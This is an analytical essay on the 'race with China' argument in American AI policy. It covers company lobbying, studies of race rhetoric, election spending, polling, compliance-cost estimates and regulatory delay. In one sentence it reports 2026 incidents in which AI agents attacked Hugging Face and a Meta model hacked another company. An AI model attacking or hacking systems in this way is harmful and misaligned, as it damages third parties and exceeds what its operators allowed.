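Technology companies made the race argument in most of the fights over American AI rules. They also used it to ask for things that have little to do with safety, such as more power plants and looser copyright law. Some of their requests conflict. Nvidia argues that the United States will win by selling its technology to the world, including China, while Anthropic wants to keep the best chips out of China.

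### What the companies have asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its future AI action plan. OpenAI's reply in March mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government, relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, the race was "effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, so a change in copyright policy would have been worth a great deal to it.

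Google made a similar case. In a passage that Abiri quotes, it described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". It too wanted copyright exceptions and federal preemption of state laws. It also complained that the Biden administration's last export rule would burden American cloud companies, and Google is one of the largest of these.

Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks, stronger security at the labs, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It went further in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent testers to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He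 also criticised people who see AI as a matter of trade policy and want to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", a goal close to what David Sacks meant by winning.

Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about new rules in US states and China's cheaper power. He soon softened the remark. Unusually, he uses the race argument against rules that slow Chinese developers as well as rules that might slow American ones.

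| Company | What it wants in China's name | How this helps the company | What fits its interest less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data centres, government adoption, freer use of copyrighted data, relief from state laws | Lower costs, public contracts, protection from lawsuits | It endorsed mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026 |
| Google | Copyright exceptions, preemption, lighter export rules for cloud services | Lower legal costs, easier sales abroad | It signed a letter defending open-weight models, though its best models are closed |
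| Anthropic | Chip controls, a ban on unauthorised distillation, mandatory testing | Weaker Chinese rivals and protection for its closed models | Testing would apply to its own models, and it refuses Chinese-owned customers |
| Meta | Data centres, chip controls, freer use of data, legal protection for distillation, no delays to releases | Lower costs and weaker Chinese rivals | It opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which compete with its own |
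| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad, support for open-weight models | More customers for its chips | Very little |

The race argument alone does not settle which policy to adopt, and companies use it to support conflicting rules on distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw unauthorised distillation because Chinese labs use it to catch up. Meta wants legal protection for distillation because American developers of open models have to compete with those labs. Each company's proposal would help its own business.

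### Zuckerberg's essay

Mark Zuckerberg gave the fullest recent version of the argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). In July he had complained that reviews lasting 30 to 60 days took "quite a meaningful amount of time" (Quartz, 2026).

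His reason was that competitors copy breakthroughs within months, which makes even a small lead valuable. But if Chinese labs copy American advances that quickly, they will also soon absorb whatever the United States gains from releasing a model a month earlier, which weakens his case. In the same essay he promised that Meta's independent board would approve safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. That review could also delay a release, so he objects mainly to delays that a government imposes.

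Some of Zuckerberg's evidence was also wrong, though his broader point about China's advantage in electricity is sound. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* quotes his claim that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online "every other week". That would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, but China's nuclear fleet had only about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after more than thirty years of building.

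Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, matches Zuckerberg's requests to Meta's business:

- Faster approval of data centres would help Meta's young cloud business.
- Chip controls would hold back the Chinese labs whose open models compete with Meta's.
- Fewer limits on training data would help Meta fight lawsuits from writers and artists.
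- Legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the work of the leading labs.

Zuckerberg's arguments closely match Meta's interests, but he also took a position that could lose the company customers. He opposed restricting foreign open-weight models and wanted American ones to win by being better, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). A ban would have removed some of Meta's strongest competitors from the American market. He may have feared that limits on Chinese open models would spread to American ones, or thought a ban wouldn't work.

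Zuckerberg has made versions of this argument for years. In 2018 he told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 Facebook shut down its own facial recognition system, citing public concern. According to The Express Tribune, he said in 2024 that a lead of five or ten years over China was not a "reasonable goal", but that a perpetual lead of six or eight months was. The US lead was still roughly six to eight months when he published his essay.

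### Studies of race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied these claims in *When the Chips Are Down*, dated 28 April 2026. The Transformer article, by one of the four, presents much of the study's case. The study traces how technology companies and investors have used the story of a race with China since 2017, and compares their statements with the policies they wanted, the contracts they won and the government jobs their associates took. This method can uncover conflicts of interest, but it can't show how often executives mention China compared with other subjects, or what officials would have done if no one had mentioned it.

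They found people with quite different aims had used the same story. Under President Biden, the story supported keeping chips from China. Many of those who shaped that policy believed AGI might come soon and give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. They included Eric Schmidt, the research groups RAND and CSET, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded both groups. Under Trump, companies and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI had more influence. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought America would win by getting the world to use its technology. Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the foreword to Trump's action plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

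Defence companies stood to gain government contracts. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The contracts show that these companies benefited from fear of China, but not that their warnings were dishonest, since they would have sought defence work anyway.

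A story about Sam Altman is stronger evidence of opportunism. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, overstated how much citing China helps when telling Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Ted Cruz and his allies cited China in arguing for the ban on state AI laws, and the ban still failed. The tactic probably works better for spending and chip controls, which most members of Congress already support, than for taking powers away from the states.

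*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the "Oversight of AI" hearings that Congress held in 2023 and 2024, meaning that it groups passages of testimony by recurring ideas. One of these ideas was "AI nationalism", which industry witnesses often used. Some warned that the United States had to preserve its lead. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Witnesses therefore used China both as a competitor that would benefit from American rules and as an example of strict regulation. These two uses are in some tension, because strict regulation would slow China down too.

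*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) applies a similar method to texts by 19 leading figures in AI. It attributes their recent turn towards celebrating technology partly to commercial competition and partly to the government's support for American leadership against China. It also reports that 18 of the 19 had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety movement. That is weak evidence, because people decline to sign letters for many reasons, and some who worried about AI thought that pause was a bad idea.

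### Money in the 2026 elections

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta created four political committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer.

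Meta also funds the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. The project's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Andreessen Horowitz used the same message a year earlier when it paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047.

The best-funded group on the other side was probably Public First Action, founded by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, less than an eighth of the combined sum that Leading the Future had raised and Meta planned to spend, though Public First Action had other donors too. Anthropic's ties to the group go beyond money, as Amodei thanked Carson for comments on his June essay.

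Public First Action also backed politicians who are tough on China. Its first advertisements supported Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, and Senator Pete Ricketts, who had sponsored a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The two sides of this campaign therefore disagreed much more about rules for American companies than about whether China was a threat.

Leading the Future often campaigned on subjects other than the race with China. Its first major target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. An affiliate of the group attacked him over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the immigration authorities. The group presumably thought Democratic voters in Manhattan would care more about deportations than about losing the AI race to China.

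### Do safety rules protect the large labs?

Critics also accuse the large labs of self-interest. A law that made open-weight models illegal or impractical would protect the companies that sell more expensive closed models. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

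The dispute became public in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models. Nvidia organised a letter defending these models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after the press reported their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

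Amodei's proposal to let the government block or reverse dangerous releases gives this accusation some support. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Open-weight developers would therefore have to satisfy the regulator completely before release, while Anthropic could fix problems afterward.

Other good reasons to worry about open models are unrelated to Anthropic's sales, including how easily users can remove their safeguards. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) asks the government to support safer American open models, which would help people who fear Chinese models without protecting closed models from competition.

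The charge has two other weaknesses. The testing Amodei proposes would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. And an American law could restrict Chinese labs' models in the United States, but it couldn't stop a company in Brazil or Indonesia from downloading them. American developers of open models, such as Meta, would have to obey the law wherever their customers were. If Anthropic's real aim were to stop Chinese competition worldwide, the chip controls it supports would work much better than safety testing.

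The timing that Stokel-Walker points to proves little on its own. Cheap Chinese models improved in 2026, but AI agents also attacked Hugging Face that year, and Meta's model hacked another company shortly before Zuckerberg published his essay, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Altman had already called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in 2015, before OpenAI had a product to protect.

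### What a motive proves

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A company that profits from the claim would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. An independent tester would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. These numbers are invented, but they show what a motive does to the reader's belief:

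- After hearing the company: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51% likely to be true
- After hearing the tester: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 80% likely to be true

The company's statement is almost worthless as evidence, because the company would have said much the same thing whether or not the claim was true. But its motive does not make the claim false. The reader should go back to thinking the claim has about a 50% chance of being true, and look for evidence from someone else.

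A speaker's motives therefore matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. CAISI and Epoch AI test how far Chinese models lag, so nobody has to take Zuckerberg's or Amodei's word for the size of the American lead. But only the labs have full records of how their models have been copied, so their claims about distillation deserve more suspicion. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more trust, and Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on Chinese models may be one.

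Critics have interests too, so dismissing every interested party would exclude almost everyone in the debate. Abiri, who argues that the case for deregulation persists because it serves companies and politicians, teaches at a law school in China. Transformer's main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, which Transformer's own article lists among the groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

### What the public thinks

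In polls, large majorities of Americans prefer safety to speed. Time reported in 2024 that Americans would welcome limits on dangerous AI even if they hampered some innovation. The most direct evidence at the time was a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

| Poll | Sample | Choice, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred care |
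| Same poll | Same | Using the American lead to stop any country building a powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, or building it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% for restrictions |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April to May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping rules |
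| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several options for superhuman AI, from never building it to building it quickly | 64% wanted none until it is proven safe, or none ever; 5% wanted fast development |

The wording of the first question favoured caution. YouGov described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people could choose it because they feared China. The second question was fairer to the race argument because it let respondents choose to outpace China instead, and support for restrictions fell to 50%. But the questions also differed in other ways, so the mention of China may not explain the drop.

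Gallup's result is harder to dismiss because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want it. The project is Eric Schmidt's organisation and wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. However, Gallup asked people whether they would accept slower development, not whether they would accept a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks the United States is years ahead could choose safety without believing that the country would lose anything. A stricter test would ask people whether they would still want the rules if those rules would probably let China overtake the United States. All four results predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

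An experiment measures the effect of mentioning China better, because researchers can give similar groups different messages and compare their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead, and others read one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

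In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the article about staying ahead had little effect, while the warning about war reduced support for more spending on military AI. Many respondents wanted both to invest in military AI and to cooperate with China on safety, and did not think they had to choose. Because even the comparison group had heard about the arms race, the experiment could not measure what happens when people first hear of it. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending rather than safety rules. Their result still gives some reason to doubt that another speech about beating China would change many voters' minds.

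## How much safety rules slow US developers

In Gallup's poll, most Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but Gallup did not specify how much more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on regulatory drag, which is the development time or money that companies lose because of a rule they must follow.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of compliance cost. Administrative costs come from paperwork, and substantive costs come from changing a product to meet a standard. Opportunity costs are what the company would have gained by using the same people and money for something else. They are the hardest to see, and they may be the largest over time because lost growth compounds.

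In a race where leads are measured in months, delays from regulation usually matter more than its financial costs, because a rich lab can hire more lawyers but cannot recover a month in which the law stopped it from training a model.

### Six kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What it costs | Likely effect on the capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Staff time for writing and publishing reports | Almost none |
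| Testing before release | The mandatory tests Amodei proposed in June 2026 | Testers, computing time and a later release | None, if development continues during the tests |
| Licensing | Schiff's MONITOR Act | A wait of unknown length for the regulator | Small for a licence to release a model, large for a licence to train one |
| Liability | The SAFE AI Act draft | Insurance, lawyers and more cautious decisions | Uncertain |
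| Limits on pace | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor | Development time | Direct |
| Differing state laws | Two deadlines for reporting the same incident | Duplicated work | Small for frontier labs |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people who want the United States to wait for China before regulating AI overlook such differences (Sunstein, 2026, in *AI Regulation and the China Question*). Congress had good reason to pass the Clean Air Act without waiting for China, since Americans benefit from cleaner air whatever China does.

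The best-known state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In early 2026, New York amended its RAISE Act to make it more like SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. They can write the report while they finish the model, so the act imposes no waiting period.

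CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. All nine have developers write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Most of the leading labs had already promised to do this. Outside evaluation is more contentious. Legislators in California and New York removed it from their bills, while Illinois recently approved SB 315, which requires it. Five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, so a law requiring such tests would add less delay than it would have in 2023.

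The cost of liability is harder to estimate, because a developer pays only if something goes wrong. If a lab had a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, its expected cost would be $5 million a year. But a lab that fears a ruinous verdict may hold back a useful product, especially an open-weight model.

Differing state laws place little extra burden on frontier labs as long as one action can satisfy all of them. A lab that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can send both reports within 72 hours. The burden would be much heavier if one state required what another prohibited.

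Business groups worry more about companies that use AI than about companies that develop it. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, warns that a coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Rules like these could slow the adoption of AI across the American economy, but they would hardly affect how good the best models are.

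State laws may also bind American labs but not their Chinese rivals. Eden (2026) points out in *New York's RAISE Act* that New York has no practical way to get records or collect fines from a Chinese developer with no American presence. How much this matters depends on how much the laws cost American labs.

### Published cost estimates

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even the highest is less than the yearly work of two full-time employees. The estimates were based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which still required outside audits, so complying with the final law probably takes less work. Language models' guesses are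 weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be hundreds of times higher to be a serious burden for a large lab.

For the EU AI Act, the most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It uses an early draft of the duties that was stricter than the final law. For a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost about €2 billion to build, the estimate has three parts:

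- Five extra staff to test the model for just over five months: €644,000
- Outside evaluation, including a second attempt after a failed first one: €410,000
- Technical documents and a quality management system: €360,000

The Future Society puts the total cost of compliance at about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the share is 1.34%, because compliance costs fall much less than training costs. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had reason to make them look cheap. But even if the real cost were ten times its estimate, compliance would take less than 1% of the investment in the larger model.

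The final EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk". The European think tank interface reports that drafters of the accompanying code of practice expected these duties to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought big companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements in a draft of the code (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). American labs that sell in Europe therefore have to do much of this work whatever Congress decides.

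Critics of the EU law often quote much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, gives a compliance cost of €400,000 per company and a projected 20% fall in European AI investment over five years. These figures come from 2021 studies of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. At the time, the draft law had no separate duties for general-purpose models. An extra €400,000 could put a start-up out of business but would be a negligible expense for a frontier lab.

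The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws like SB 53 and RAISE in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large lab to do similar work, about a thousandth of his low guess for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

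For comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Doubling that gives about $13 billion a year, which is almost certainly less than a leading lab spends now.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | RAISE Act as of June 2025, first year | $0.2 million to $0.6 million, at an assumed $200 an hour | Less than 0.005% |
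| The Future Society | Draft EU duties, one very large model | €1.4 million, or about $1.6 million | 0.01% |
| Astral Codex Ten | Testing under laws like SB 53 and RAISE | $25 million | 0.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten | The same laws, with staff, complexity and delay | 1% of training costs | At most 1% |

Suppose complying with safety rules used 2% of a lab's compute, the highest of Alexander's figures. If research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, the lab's research would slow by about 1%, a loss of about a week over two years.

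### A worked example of delay

This example uses invented rules and dates. An American lab begins seven months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and finishes a new model every six months, or four in two years.

Under the first rule, the lab must test each model for 30 days before releasing it, but it can keep developing the next one during the test. Customers get every model a month late. The lab still finishes its fourth model on the same day it would have without the rule, so its capability lead does not change. Its lead in released models falls from seven months to six and stays there, because the delays do not accumulate.

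The second rule slows development itself by 5%. Over two years the lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 months of progress, and the total loss keeps growing as long as the rule is in force.

The third rule requires the same 30-day test but makes the lab stop development until the test is over, so the delays add up to 4 × 30 = 120 days, or about four months.

| Rule | Capability lead lost in two years | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
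|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test, development continues | None | 0% | 0% |
| Development 5% slower | 1.2 months | 20% | 13% |
| 30-day test, development stops | About 4 months | 67% | 44% |

The details of a testing rule therefore matter more than the length of the test. Zuckerberg's warning about slowing American releases "even by a month" applies mostly to rules that delay release, which reduce a company's sales but don't necessarily reduce the country's AI capability. Late release does slow research somewhat, because the lab earns less money and learns later how its model fails in ordinary use, but it also makes Chinese labs wait longer to distil the model.

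Only a heavy regulatory burden would slow a lab by 5%. By the square-root rule, a regulation would have to take away about 10% of the lab's compute to do so, which is five times Alexander's highest figure. Disclosure laws slow labs by far less than 5%, but a limit on the pace of development could easily slow them by more.

### Costs missing from the compliance budget

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, accepts most of his points but rejects his way of measuring cost. It argues that a company cannot separate its testers and lawyers from everyone else. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. The reply argues that the department slows the business by far more than that, because engineers have to wait for answers, attend meetings and drop ideas that might cause trouble.

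This is the best objection to the low estimates, though he doesn't measure the slowdown. If friction raised the loss of research speed from 1% to 5%, the result would be the 1.2 months in the example above. Much of that friction would exist without new laws, because the labs already test their models to protect their customers and reputations.

He also fears that compliance will put off talented young researchers, and that small rules will grow into large ones, as they did in aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The first fear looks exaggerated, since more than 1,200 employees of leading labs have asked for the means to slow AI down. As for the second, state bills have so far become less demanding as they moved through the legislatures, though a serious accident could reverse that trend. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, and that none of the newer bills in California,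 Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

AI could reduce some of the delay that safety rules cause. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run safety tests, write reports and watch for incidents at little cost. They suggest that a law could take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Frontier labs would be among the first to benefit, but automation cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

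### Evidence from European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. It provides some of the strongest evidence that regulation can hurt a technology industry.

The economist Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and the number of new apps to fall by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect. In an early version of their study, European technology companies had about 18% fewer deals a week than expected from the comparison with American deals, and raised about 40% less money per deal.

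These effects are large but apply mainly to small companies. An app developer with two employees may give up if complying with the law requires legal advice, while a lab that spends billions can hire a compliance team. The 8% fall in profits that Brookings cites matches a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, who compared firms with more and less exposure to European customers. They found large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

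The GDPR also limited the use of personal data, the main input for many apps. In AI, a strict copyright rule on training data would be a closer equivalent than a safety test, which leaves the developer free to use the same data and chips. The privacy studies are therefore a good reason to exempt small companies from AI rules, as SB 53 largely does, but they provide little evidence about whether the rules would slow OpenAI or Google.

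Most of Europe's weakness in technology has causes other than the GDPR. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames the gap with the United States mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

### Evidence from environmental law

In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed decades of research on whether environmental rules drive industry abroad, covering trade, jobs, productivity, innovation and where companies build their factories. They found small harmful effects in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers mattered far more.

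The effects can be larger for the plants that a rule affects most. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson compared US counties with stricter and looser air-quality rules, using about 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. They estimated that the stricter rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%. That is close to the 5% slowdown in the worked example, and it came from rules that changed how factories operated.

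Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He cites a review by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb as evidence that environmental rules consistently have this effect, but their most common finding was no statistically significant effect. Dechezleprêtre and Sato did find that rules encouraged cleaner technology, though the benefits to the regulated companies did not appear to cover their costs. Abiri's evidence from AI is even weaker. He mentions a survey in which investors welcomed clear regulation, but it was about digital assets.

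The environmental studies are useful for judging whether rules would make AI labs leave the country. Labs would probably stay, because they need American chips, investors and researchers, and state laws like RAISE apply to any developer that offers its models in the state. The studies are less useful for judging how rules affect a close race, because a steel company can stay in business for decades after its costs rise by 1%, while even a small delay might matter to a lab with a lead of a few months.

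Licensing has caused much longer delays in other industries. According to figures Abiri cites, the US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and about 9.9 months in recent years. Even the shorter time is longer than the US lead in AI. The improvement suggests that a regulator works faster with enough staff and fixed deadlines, which would matter a great deal under a bill like the MONITOR Act.

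### What China requires of its own developers

In January 2025, David Sacks complained that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Abiri notes that China had been requiring security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, a stricter rule than the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes how Beijing built up its rules in stages as the technology developed:

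- Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details of them with the government.
- Since August 2023, generative AI services of that kind have needed a security assessment and a filing before they open to the public.
- A technical standard from February 2024 tells developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable.
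- Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

Much of this testing is censorship, since it checks whether a model will undermine the Communist Party as well as whether it will help someone commit a crime. Censorship still takes developers' time, so the rules show how much oversight an AI industry can bear while still moving fast, but they are weak evidence of how well that oversight prevents catastrophes.

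The best-known delay affected ERNIE Bot, a chatbot that the search company Baidu presented in March 2023 but could not open to everyone until the end of August. Abiri attributes the delay of about six months to the security assessment, though the government was still writing the rules for most of that time. Baidu announced a better version of the underlying model in June, so the rules delayed the product without stopping development, like the first rule in the worked example.

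Approvals then became much faster. Beijing approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Most of the leading Chinese models won approval within weeks once the paperwork was standard. The 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese lab can train a new model without seeking approval.

China has stayed roughly as far behind the United States as it was when its own AI rules began. The rules clearly did not cripple Chinese labs, but nobody knows how far behind the labs would be without them, and the chip shortage probably slowed the labs much more. Ruwitch (2026) reported in July, in *Who should regulate global AI?*, that Beijing now also wants a larger part in global regulation.

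The Chinese example weakens the claim that any required check before release would make the United States lose its lead. It does not support limiting the pace of development, because China has never imposed such a limit.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

Some supporters of regulation think slowing US developers would reduce the country's lead even less than these estimates suggest, because Chinese labs depend on American progress. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says China relies on distillation because its computing power is limited.

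In a simple model, the American lead is *G* months of progress, measured at today's American pace. Each month, American labs make *L* months of progress and Chinese labs make *a* months through their own work. Chinese labs also gain *kG* months by copying, since a larger lead leaves them more to copy. The lead therefore changes by *L* − *a* − *kG* each month.

Suppose the lead is seven months and stays steady while American labs work at full speed (*L* = 1). If Chinese labs would make half their present progress on their own, then *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.07. The table shows the lead after American labs have worked more slowly for two years.

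| Chinese progress that comes from their own work | Lead if US labs slow by 5% | Lead if US labs slow by half |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.8 months | None, with China 5 months ahead |
| Half of it | 6.4 months | 1.3 months |
| None of it | 6.7 months | 3.6 months |

When Chinese labs copy American ones, a US slowdown slows them too, so the US loses less of its lead. The lead still shrinks in every case, because Chinese labs can go on learning from models that American labs have already released and will catch up somewhat before they slow down. With a 5% slowdown, the loss is small even if Chinese labs copy nothing. If US developers slow by half, the loss depends almost entirely on how much of the Chinese labs' progress is their own, which nobody has measured.

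The claim fails once American labs slow to the speed that Chinese labs could reach alone, because the whole lead then eventually disappears. Chinese labs would reach a higher speed alone if they got more chips, through smuggling, looser export controls or their own factories. They could also overtake American labs by finding a better method that American labs lacked. And if AI systems begin to do most AI research, a Chinese lab with a good enough model might no longer need to copy American labs.

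American policy could also make Chinese labs less dependent on the American pace. Amodei wants both a crackdown on distillation and a slowdown. A successful crackdown would put Chinese labs further behind at first, but a later American slowdown would then do less to slow them.

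## Whether racing weakens safeguards and national security

The last premise of the race argument is that losing ground to China would do more harm than weaker safeguards. If so, even a small delay might be worth avoiding. Critics reply that the race is itself dangerous, because they expect developers who fear losing to cut safeguards. They also think a country could lead in AI and still end up less secure.

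### A model of the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

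Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

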